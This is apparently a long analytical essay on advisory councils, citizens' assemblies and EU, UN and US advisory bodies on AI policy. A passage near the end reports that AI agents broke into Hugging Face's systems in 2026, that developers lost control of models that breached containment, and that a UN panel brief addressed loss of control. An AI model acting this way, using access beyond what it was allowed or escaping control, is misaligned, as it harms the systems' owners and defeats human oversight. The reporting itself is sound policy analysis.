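The main exception came in September 2025, when members voted down a government bill to recognise same-sex partnerships by 71 to 14, with one abstention. It was the first bill they had rejected that term (RTHK, *Lawmakers veto same-sex union recognition bill*, 2025). The requirement for separate majorities did not apply, because it was a government bill. The vote shows that even members approved by the authorities can reject a government proposal, but ministers accepted the defeat calmly, and loyal members could safely disagree with them on this subject.

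### What a vote adds to advice

Giving a chamber a vote doesn't make politicians ask for its advice. Slovenia's Assembly can request an opinion from the National Council, but according to the Venice Commission it has never done so. France's council, which is only advisory, gets a few requests a year.

The Seanad has an advantage over an advisory council because its advice arrives in time and the minister has to listen. A bill cannot skip the Seanad, and the minister usually attends the debate and answers the senators. In the invented example for the EU's advisory committee, an opinion had a 5 per cent chance of influencing a law. A compulsory debate would raise this to 20 per cent by guaranteeing a timely hearing, even though the argument was no more persuasive. The Seanad's influence on amendments seems to come more from this guaranteed hearing than from its power to delay.

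Because of party discipline, most senators will not press a minister from their own party very hard. University senators, whom parties control least, have been among the most active, and nine of them are among the 13 senators who sponsored the most private members' bills between 1922 and 2020. Slovenia's Council is freer to oppose the government, but its veto mostly leads to a second vote, with no chance to settle the disagreement.

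### Could a veto work without anyone using it?

Defenders of a veto can reply that counting votes misses its main effect. Ministers who expect opposition may change a bill before they introduce it, so the chamber doesn't need to vote against it. On this view, the Seanad's two rejections since 1937 might be a sign of strength.

The size of this effect depends on how likely the veto is to succeed. Suppose a law is worth 100 to a government, and a veto would defeat it 2 per cent of the time. The government should accept only changes that reduce the law's value to it by less than 2. If its majority shrinks and the risk rises to 20 per cent, it should accept changes that reduce that value by up to 20. A government that can easily find 46 votes has little reason to change anything, apart from avoiding delay and embarrassment. Slovenian ministers also do not seem to have worked hard to prevent vetoes,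 since there were at least nine in under two years. In Ireland, the government's near-automatic majority explains the lack of rejections more simply than hidden concessions do.

Researchers could test for hidden concessions by comparing periods when the governing majority was thin with periods when it was comfortable. For each period, they would count how many of the objections functional groups raised during consultation on the first draft had been met by the time the government introduced the bill. Slovenian constitutional laws, which the Council cannot veto, would be a rough control group. If the government met 12 per cent of objections to ordinary laws under a thin majority and 8 per cent under a comfortable one, while the figures for constitutional laws were 7 and 6 per cent, the veto might account for three percentage points, which is the four-point difference for ordinary laws minus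 the one-point difference for constitutional laws.

Constitutional laws are rare and need a two-thirds majority, so ministers must already negotiate over them with the opposition. Researchers could interview the officials who draft ordinary bills about which clauses they changed for fear of a veto, and check the answers against dated drafts, since officials may misremember why a clause disappeared.

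## What governments did with proposals from citizens chosen by lot

In every council and chamber discussed so far, somebody decided who could be a candidate or who could vote, and capture usually began there. A lottery has no candidates, so parties cannot pack a list. A citizen drawn by lot serves once, so she has no seat to defend and owes her place to nobody. This is the main attraction of sortition for a body like France's CESE, whose members come from organised groups. There was also public pressure. Pochon (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, recalls that the yellow vest protesters of 2018 mainly demanded a more direct part in political decisions, and the climate convention followed a year later.

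If an industry employs 2 per cent of adults, a true lottery for 150 seats would give its employees about three, and the chance that they get 15 is less than one in a million. But people can refuse to serve. If the industry's employees are ten times as likely as others to accept, they make up about 17 per cent of the volunteers and would get about 25 seats on average.

### From 16,200 letters to 60 people

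Organisers try to correct for this with a stratified lottery, drawing from the volunteers so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. For Belgium's 2024 panel on AI, the organisers sent 16,200 letters, half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). They received 1,170 replies, about 7 per cent, and drew 60 people from these. Members received €320, and parents could use free childcare. Even so, 47 per cent of the panel had some higher education, against a target of 41 per cent.

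EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports how the mix of candidates for a Swiss assembly shifted at each stage of recruitment. Of 7,000 people, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. University graduates made up 44 per cent of the people who answered and 49 per cent of the willing, while people on the right fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The final draw of 40 more than corrected the rise in graduates, bringing them down to 37.5 per cent, but only partly corrected the fall in people on the right. Stratification can only correct imbalances in traits that organisers measure, and few organisers ask volunteers which industry they work in.

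The members then meet over several weekends. They hear experts and interested parties, ask for more information, draft proposals in small groups and vote on them together.

### The climate convention's rival scores

President Emmanuel Macron asked the climate convention how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. In June 2020 the 150 citizens gave him 149 proposals. He rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, which allowed him to say that he had accepted 98 per cent.

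In 2021, while the government's climate bill was before parliament, the news site Reporterre found that the government had kept about a tenth of the proposals unchanged, weakened more than a third and dropped about half. The citizens had met again that February to grade the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

These scores differ mostly because they count different things. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, so a minister can count the proposal as adopted even if a critic considers it gutted. Every count also weights all proposals equally, although compulsory energy renovation of buildings by 2040, which the government rejected, would have cut emissions far more than most of the others. Comparing the estimated tonnes of carbon saved with what the full package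 would have saved would be more useful than any of the percentages.

Macron's "without filter" promise caused some of the damage, because it led the citizens to expect that he would try to make parliament pass their proposals, which he had no power to do.

### The end-of-life convention and its law

The second convention had a narrower subject. In 2022 the prime minister asked whether the rules on end-of-life care suited the situations people face or needed changing. The CESE ran the convention of 184 citizens from December 2022 to April 2023. About three-quarters of those voting wanted to allow some form of assisted dying, and the final report also set out the minority's views.

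The French government introduced an assisted dying bill in April 2024, but it lapsed when Macron dissolved the National Assembly that June. A deputy, Olivier Falorni, then introduced his own bill. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected it three times before the Assembly passed it for good on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241. The prime minister asked the Constitutional Council to review it (LCP's *Aide à mourir*), and on 14 August the Council upheld the whole law with some reservations, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026). According to 24matins' *Aide à mourir : le Conseil valide la loi avec trois réserves majeures* (2026), the law should take effect in early 2027, once the government has issued the decrees.

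This is the clearest case of France acting on a convention's proposals, and it took more than three years. It is harder to say whether the convention caused the law, because Macron had made the subject a commitment of his second term and polls had long shown a large majority in favour. The convention probably helped by showing that people who disagreed about death could discuss it calmly for months. That may have reassured nervous deputies, but the convention did not persuade the Senate.

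In April 2018 the CESE's own members recommended letting doctors give a lethal medicine to some dying patients who asked for it, but no law followed. Five years later the citizens chosen by lot reached a similar conclusion, and a bill came within a year. Macron's position had changed in between, so the lottery doesn't fully explain the different outcome, but a vote by ordinary citizens was probably more useful to a president who wanted to act than another opinion from the council.

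### The CESE as host

A convention's proposals are the citizens' own. The CESE provides the building, staff and timetable, and its members may later adopt their own opinion on the same subject, as they did on end-of-life care in 2023. The Court of Accounts' praise for that convention reflects the council's ability to organise and is little evidence of the quality of its members' advice.

The CESE's published totals make its citizens' conventions easy to confuse with its wider consultations. It reports that 60,000 citizens took part in its work between 2021 and 2026, through 22 exercises that include online consultations. The two conventions of those years had just over 300 members combined, about 0.5% of that total.

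The second of these conventions, held in 2025 at the request of François Bayrou, then prime minister, was about children's time, meaning the school day, the school week and the holidays. About 130 citizens delivered their proposals that November, including a five-day week with lighter school days and later starts for teenagers. Recent French governments have not lasted much longer than the several months a convention takes, and by then Bayrou had lost a confidence vote and left office. The proposals therefore went to a government that had not requested them.

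No government asked for the current convention. Vie publique's *Convention citoyenne sur les finances publiques : le tirage au sort a débuté* describes it as the first that the CESE has called on its own initiative. From 27 November 2026 to 21 March 2027, 150 citizens are considering how to regain control of public finances, reduce the deficit and prepare for the future. Lesueur says their scenarios will go to the new president's government and parliament in 2027.

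The citizens will report in the middle of a presidential campaign in which two candidates want to abolish the council hosting them. If the citizens produce something politicians can use, the council will have a strong argument for its survival. It therefore has a reason to want a popular result, but no reason to prefer any particular budget.

### What legislators say about citizen panels

*Consulting Citizens?* (Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký, 2026) examines debates held between 2020 and 2023 in the European Parliament, several national parliaments and meetings of committees from both levels. Most speakers, across party families, welcomed citizen panels in EU policymaking as long as the panels stayed advisory. The researchers expected national legislators to be more sceptical than members of the European Parliament but found no significant difference.

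A minority wanted to share power, in two incompatible ways. Greens, the radical left and some liberals wanted panels to make binding recommendations. Eurosceptic and far-right members distrusted panels that EU institutions organise and wanted referendums instead.

These are speeches, and a politician risks nothing by praising a panel in a debate, but governments' actions support the same conclusion. Hundreds of randomly selected citizens took part in the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022. The European Parliament then requested treaty reform based on the Conference's proposals, but national governments declined to open it. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), written for Luxembourg's parliament, compared eight lasting schemes in Europe and found that most were strictly consultative and that their impact depended heavily on political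 commitment. This is what one would expect if elected houses keep rival bodies weak, whether those bodies' members are chosen by trade or by lot.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Governments and universities have held a few such panels on AI and related technology.

The Belgian panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. In nine messages, it asked, among other things, that AI help workers without replacing them, that a human stay involved in decisions, and that Europe seek global agreements. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, convened its assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The assembly's 40 members proposed a federal AI office, more support for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans.

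In 2023 the European Commission ran a third panel, on virtual worlds, a subject close enough to AI to be useful. Petit and Oleart observed every session of this panel and the Belgian one for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026).

| Panel | Members | Question | Output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, virtual worlds, 2023 | 150 | What should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds? | 23 recommendations | A Commission strategy that July cited the panel |
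| Belgium, AI, 2024 | 60 | How should AI develop in Europe, with what risks, and what should Europe focus on for five years? | Nine key messages | The prime minister thanked the panel and the foreign ministry promised to pass its work on |
| French-speaking Switzerland, AI, 2025 | 40 | The members chose five issues themselves | 20 proposals | A university had convened it, so no government owed a reply |

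The Belgian prime minister told the panel's members, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", according to the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. He could promise little on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, because EU negotiators had agreed it in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. The organisers hoped instead to influence the EU's five-year strategic agenda, which national leaders adopted in June 2024.

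The panel's messages were too broad for anyone to check easily whether a government had followed them. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the consultancy that helped run the panel, describes them as a general direction to follow. The organisers reasonably chose this format because detailed advice on AI would quickly become outdated. But a government can claim to have followed a wish like "help people without replacing them" whatever it does.

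More such panels may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Others want a permanent assembly on AI.

### Does a lottery prevent capture?

A government or company cannot choose members who are drawn by lot, but it may try to influence the wording of the question and the choice of speakers and facilitators.

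Petit and Oleart argue that both panels they watched were "citizenwashing", meaning that they used citizens to give existing policy a democratic look. The question for the panel on virtual worlds assumed that Europe should build them, and the organisers showed members a promotional video by the carmaker Renault with no critical reply. The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. A moderator also cut off a participant who asked why a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel.

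Their most serious finding is that the organisers thought the members had become too critical of AI, and changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend to restore the balance. Over the whole panel, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Learning more could explain these changes, but so could hearing speakers who were friendlier to AI. If the organisers had given the same questionnaire to 60 of the 1,110 volunteers they had not selected, they could at least have ruled out a general change in public opinion.

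The charge that the panels simply reproduced official policy seems too strong to me. Petit and Oleart could observe only the French-speaking groups in Belgium, and agreement with a policy does not prove that anyone steered the members towards it. The Belgian citizens also wrote that monopolies in AI are unsustainable and suggested that a robot tax could pay for training, neither of which a technology company would have asked for. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU admitted in *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act.

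A friendly host can also influence the result. The EPFL AI Center, which does research on AI, hosted an assembly that called for long-term research funding. The members may well have wanted that anyway, since respondents to the centre's survey trusted universities more than any other institution, but there would be less doubt if the host had had nothing to gain.

Private sponsors can also choose an assembly's subject. In September 2026 the engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici launched an assembly of 156 citizens on the dilemmas of climate change. *Nous nous sommes auto-saisis* (Trentesaux, 2026) reports that the assembly hopes to influence the presidential election. Its members were selected as randomly as those of other assemblies, but the sponsor who chose the subject has well-known views on energy.

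Defenders of sortition can answer some of these criticisms well. Every inquiry needs a question, but an organiser can let others choose it. In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent council of citizens who have served on earlier panels picks the subjects for new ones. In the French finance convention, a governance committee set the question, and members can ask for additional hearings. The question presupposes that the deficit should fall, but members could use those hearings to challenge that. Outsiders will also try to influence members. Attac France's *Les participants à la Convention citoyenne sur les finances publiques* describes how the campaign group greeted them with fake 100-billion-euro notes to argue for taxing the very rich. Attac did this openly, which is much less worrying than a quiet change of speakers.

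Economic councils could help choose the experts who speak to citizens' panels. Petit and Oleart complain that these panels push aside unions and associations, the groups that sit on a council like the CESE. If employers and unions each chose some of the speakers, neither could control what the citizens heard. Groups without a seat on the council would still depend on others to invite their experts.

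Members can also write their own summary, which gives the organisers one less chance to soften it. The Belgian members drafted and approved their report's opening text and voted on each message, though staff decided the format.

Accountability is the hardest problem. Voters can remove a deputy who passes a bad law, and a union can replace its delegate, but no one can hold a citizen drawn by lot to account in these ways once the panel ends. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The usual reply is that the panel only advises, so elected politicians remain responsible. That is true, but it also leaves them free to ignore the advice.

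The CESE (2025) supports a proposal from the Court of Accounts to consider writing into law the principle that public authorities must account to citizens for what they do with the results. Such a duty would have been useful after the climate convention if it had obliged ministers to explain each proposal they rejected or changed, though they could still have given poor reasons.

Another answer is to let the whole electorate decide. In Oregon, 24 registered voters, chosen at random to reflect the electorate, spend five days examining a ballot measure. They hear its supporters and opponents, then write a single page with the facts that most of them consider accurate and important and the best arguments on each side. The state prints the page in the official guide sent to every voter. Pochon reports that many voters read these pages, understood the measures better, and in some cases changed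 their vote. A French constitutional bill, on which she reported in February 2026, would give a panel of 150 a similar job before citizen-initiated referendums. Since the panel would have no power to decide anything, there would be little need to hold it accountable. This approach only works for questions that can be put to a referendum, which excludes most of the technical rules that governments make.

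## The record so far of advisory bodies on AI

Most rules on AI are too detailed for a referendum, and governments drafting them have relied more on experts and organised interests than on citizens drawn by lot. The European Union has the longest record of taking such advice. It has had an expert group, an advisory forum, a scientific panel and committees that draft technical standards, and the EESC has issued opinions on AI since 2017. Most of this advice concerns one law, the AI Act of 2024, so we can compare it with what legislators passed.

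### The expert group and its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which had 52 members and only advisory power. The group had to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment, and it finished its work in 2020.

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobby associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. Ten members came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four were experts in ethics. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobby association with a seat. The group's chairman also sat on SAP's supervisory board.

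Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to drop the term. The guidelines published in April 2019 discuss "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who was also on the losing side of the argument, gave a similar account and blamed the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

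Academics as well as companies pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that might become independent of people. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and only a footnote remained. Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger with text that the group left out, was also disappointed with the result.

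Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning that companies encourage ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws. He still thought the guidelines were the best text on the subject anywhere, according to extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. A good text can still delay a law, and there is some evidence of delay here. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late, and the Commission did not propose a law until April 2021. But the bill was long and complicated, and might have taken as long to draft without the group.

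European Commission (2022), an answer to a question from the European Parliament, defends the group's membership. By the end the group had 50 members, 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. The Commission argued that the group needed companies of different types and sizes because its work covered research, business and law as well as ethics. This is a good reason to hear from many companies but a weaker reason to give them nearly half the seats, because the group could have questioned them as witnesses.

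### What reached the AI Act

Lawmakers adopted much of the expert group's advice. Its guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and transparency. The Act's preamble lists all seven (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*), and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. Several of the requirements have close counterparts in the binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or banks use for credit decisions. However, the preamble is not legally binding, and the Act leaves environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

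The Commission chose the group's members, set their subject and then drafted the bill, so it was largely taking advice it had asked for. Even so, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, its first plan for a law, showed that it had not listened to its own experts.

More surprisingly, three of the four deleted red lines have counterparts in the Act. It bans social scoring and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The fourth red line, on autonomous weapons, has no counterpart because the Act does not cover military uses.

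Industry members of the expert group could remove the phrase "red lines" from its advisory guidelines, but they could not keep the ideas behind it out of the Act, which the Parliament and national governments had to pass. An interest group that captures a body does less damage if the body can only advise. If the law had needed the expert group's consent, 26 industry votes out of 52 would have been enough to block the bans. The deletion may have delayed the bans, since five years passed between the guidelines and the Act, but they might not have come any sooner if the red lines had stayed in.

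### An Advisory Forum of 174 members

The AI Act created two standing advisory bodies, an Advisory Forum of interested parties under Article 67 and a scientific panel of independent experts under Article 68. The European Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had appointed both (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, where national governments are represented. According to the European Commission's *Article 67*, it may write opinions and recommendations at their request. The article does not mention own-initiative opinions, but the Forum could raise other subjects in the annual report it must publish on its activities. Referral to the Forum is mandatory in one area. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult it when asking standards bodies to write technical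 rules or drafting such rules itself.

The EU AI Act requires its Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial side, small firms and others. The Commission picked 174 members from more than 700 applicants. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts only 36 from organisations registered as non-profit, about 21 per cent, and argues that this is not balanced. That figure does not settle the question, because universities also count as non-commercial and some may not be among the 36, while a trade association can register as a non-profit and still speak for companies. A better count would sort all 174 members by whether their organisation or its members sell or use AI for profit. ECNL also has an interest in the question, since one of its staff sits on the Forum.

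The Forum's members chose one co-chair from each side. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, for the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata for the commercial side. Having a co-chair gives the smaller side some protection, but the larger side could still outvote it if the Forum decides by majority.

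The Forum started late. The Commission finished choosing its members nine months after applications closed. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers protested against the delay (EDRi, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 2026). According to ECNL, the Forum missed the preparation of guidelines on high-risk systems and of the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, because of the delay. Without members, the Forum could not give an opinion, so it could not complain, as other councils can, that its opinion had been ignored.

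The Forum first met on 19 June and adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November. At the November meeting, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, presented possible subjects for advice, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. By late 2026 the Forum was working but had barely begun to advise. Its size will push work into smaller groups, since a single round in which each of the 174 members spoke for five minutes would take fourteen and a half hours. Germany's council of 1920 had the same problem, and its committees soon did nearly all the work. The balance of members in the Forum's subgroups will therefore probably matter more than the balance in the full meeting.

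### A scientific panel that can raise the alarm

The scientific panel has 60 experts, appointed for two years in a personal capacity, and no seats for companies. Its rules are stricter than the Forum's. Members must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers and must declare their interests publicly. No country may have more than three experts, and at least 80 per cent must come from the EU and its close partners such as Norway (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

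The panel can act without a request. If a simple majority of its members (at least 31 of 60) suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". A third of the members, or 20, can authorise a request for the Commission to demand documents from a company, though the AI Office may refuse it. Under Article 90, the Commission may use its powers after an alert but does not have to. These powers are advisory, but an alert creates a record that an official would have to explain if the model later caused harm.

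In July 2025, Commission officials planned to rely on the expert panel's alerts from that August until the Commission gained full investigative powers a year later, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission did not appoint the experts until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

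The panel has since quickly influenced the AI Office's inquiries. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say, among other things, when their models had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

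This fits the research on the EU's older committees, since the AI Office wanted to question two companies and the panel knew what to ask. But adding questions to a letter is easy for the Commission. A better test will be whether the Commission acts on advice that would delay a product or lead to a fine. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories ask the European Council, where national leaders meet, to make sure the Commission follows its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first regular work.

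### An old council on a new subject

The EESC issued its first opinion on AI in 2017, on its own initiative. According to Robohub's *Artificial intelligence*, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller of the workers' group, called for a "human in command" approach, in which people decide whether, when and how to use AI, and the opinion identified 11 fields for action. The EESC adopted its *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by 207 votes to none.

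The EESC also adopted its opinion on the AI Act almost unopposed, by 225 votes to 3 (*KI-Verordnung*, 2021, German text). The vote took place on 22 September 2021, 107 days after the Parliament asked for the opinion on 7 June, which is close to the committee's average. The parliamentary committees in charge of the bill voted some twenty months later, in May 2023, so lateness cannot explain why legislators rejected any of the advice. The table compares the EESC's main recommendations with the Act as passed in 2024.

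| What the EESC recommended | What the Act contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the ban on social scoring to private organisations | The ban applies to anyone | Yes |
| Clarify the bans on subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerable people, so that they cover harmful manipulation | Also bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Mostly |
| Ban automated biometric recognition in public and private spaces, with very specific exceptions | Bans live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions, and a few other uses such as reading emotions at work | Partly |
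| Include all the requirements in the expert group's guidelines | Makes some binding and leaves others to voluntary codes | Partly |
| Let people harmed by AI complain and obtain redress | People can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions, but the Act creates no right to compensation | Partly |
| Make outside assessment compulsory for all high-risk AI | Providers of most systems in areas such as hiring and credit assess themselves | No |
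| Reserve certain decisions for humans | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems but sets aside no class of decisions | No |

The EESC's *AI Act* welcomed the legislators' provisional agreement on the Act for taking up "several crucial recommendations", citing the wider ban on social scoring. That ban matches the EESC's request exactly, but Europe's data protection authorities had asked for the same change in June 2021, three months before the EESC, and the expert group's deleted red lines had covered it in 2019. The Commission's bill already banned social scoring by public authorities, so legislators only had to widen the ban. The EESC may have helped, but the Act would probably have included the wider ban anyway.

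The Act departs furthest from the EESC's advice on outside assessment, the recommendation that would have cost companies the most money. This is what the theory of concentrated interests predicts, though officials also doubted there would be enough qualified assessors for every high-risk system.

Muller has worked in several of these bodies. She had belonged to the expert group, according to *EESC approves Catelijne Muller's Opinion on the EU AI Act*, and she wrote the EESC opinion that asked legislators to adopt all of the group's requirements. In June 2026 the Commission appointed her to the Advisory Forum, as her organisation announced (ALLAI, 2026). One person can carry an idea from body to body for years, and comparing a single opinion with a single law would not show this. When three bodies recommend the same thing, they may therefore not have reached that view independently.

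The near-unanimity ended when the EESC turned to AI at work. Its employers' group voted against an opinion on "pro-worker AI" and proposed its own text, which argued that existing law was enough. The employers lost by 136 votes to 112, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*, but won enough support for the committee to attach their text to the opinion. Employers and unions had agreed easily about social scoring, which few of their members practise or are subjected to, but they split over jobs, where their agreement would be most useful to a government.

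### Who writes the technical standards

The AI Act sets many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards specify how to measure accuracy and what to document, and a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The people who draft these standards therefore have more practical influence than most advisers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and the work went to their joint committee, JTC 21.

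The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 people taking part in JTC 21 for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent, while 9 per cent came from civil society (Euronews, 2025). At least 13 of the 54 worked for Microsoft, IBM, Google or Amazon. When the campaigners asked about these figures, the Commission replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the drafting much more closely than usual (European Commission, 2025).

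The count of individuals comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and outsiders cannot easily check it. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, noted that JTC 21 does not publish who its members and experts are, and that companies make up most of the membership of the national standards bodies. Those bodies cast the formal votes, so the count is a better guide to who does the drafting than to who decides.

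The usual defence of such committees is that company engineers who build AI systems know which tests work and what a record of a system's decisions can contain, so a standard that ignored their knowledge might be useless. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw partly accept this argument in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They think the standard-setting process works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety, but falls seriously short on fundamental rights.

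JTC 21's experience supports them. The Act lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, says the working group he convenes did not write a standard for this provision because it is a permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked specific knowledge, in particular of how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". The committee had plenty of company experts, but data protection lawyers and civil rights groups might have supplied the knowledge it lacked.

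Those groups find it hard to take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) reports that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time required. A company can pay several people to attend meetings for years, while a consumer group may have one employee for all of its technology work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the ETUC, Europe's main trade union confederation, reports that anyone from a participating country can comment during a draft's public enquiry without belonging to a standards body, but that the committee would strictly limit the time for dealing with comments. If a draft drew 1,000 comments and the committee set aside 40 hours, each would get less than two and a half minutes.

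Corporate Europe Observatory has complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into whether the Commission makes sure that the standards bodies work openly (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Advisory Forum could in theory provide another check, but CEN and CENELEC are permanent members, and the Commission sent them its original request three years before the Forum existed.

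### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two institutions in one resolution, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in early 2026, although the United States objected. Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel's annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

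The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026. According to the panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People stopped this incident, but that does not assure that they can control more capable agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it raises the possibility that states will have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem instead of leaving it to corporate governance.

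The panel released the brief unedited so that it would be ready when world leaders gathered in New York, about two months after the break-in. The EESC takes four months on average to produce an opinion. The panel was faster partly because 40 scientists assessing an event do not have to negotiate a compromise between employers and unions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Security Council that AI companies admit the risk of catastrophe, and called for licensing of the most advanced AI.

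This is a good example of agenda effectiveness, but it is hard to credit to the panel alone. The break-in was already world news, and Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, could probably have drawn attention without his position on the panel. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel. The brief's effect on policy is unknown, and the United States, whose laws bind OpenAI and Anthropic most directly, had opposed the panel's membership.

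The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss AI. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments can discuss the panel's annual report there, but the Dialogue cannot bind them.

### Short-lived bodies in the United States

On paper, the US National AI Advisory Committee is much like the EU's early expert group. A 2020 law provided for it to advise the president, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its members. The first members, in 2022, included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM and an official of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. In a 2023 report, the committee urged wider use of a risk management framework that NIST, a government standards agency, had just published. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told officials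 to draw on the framework when they wrote rules for the government's own use of AI. The order matched the committee's advice, but as with many such matches, the government might well have used its own agency's framework without the advice. The advice lost its main effect when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

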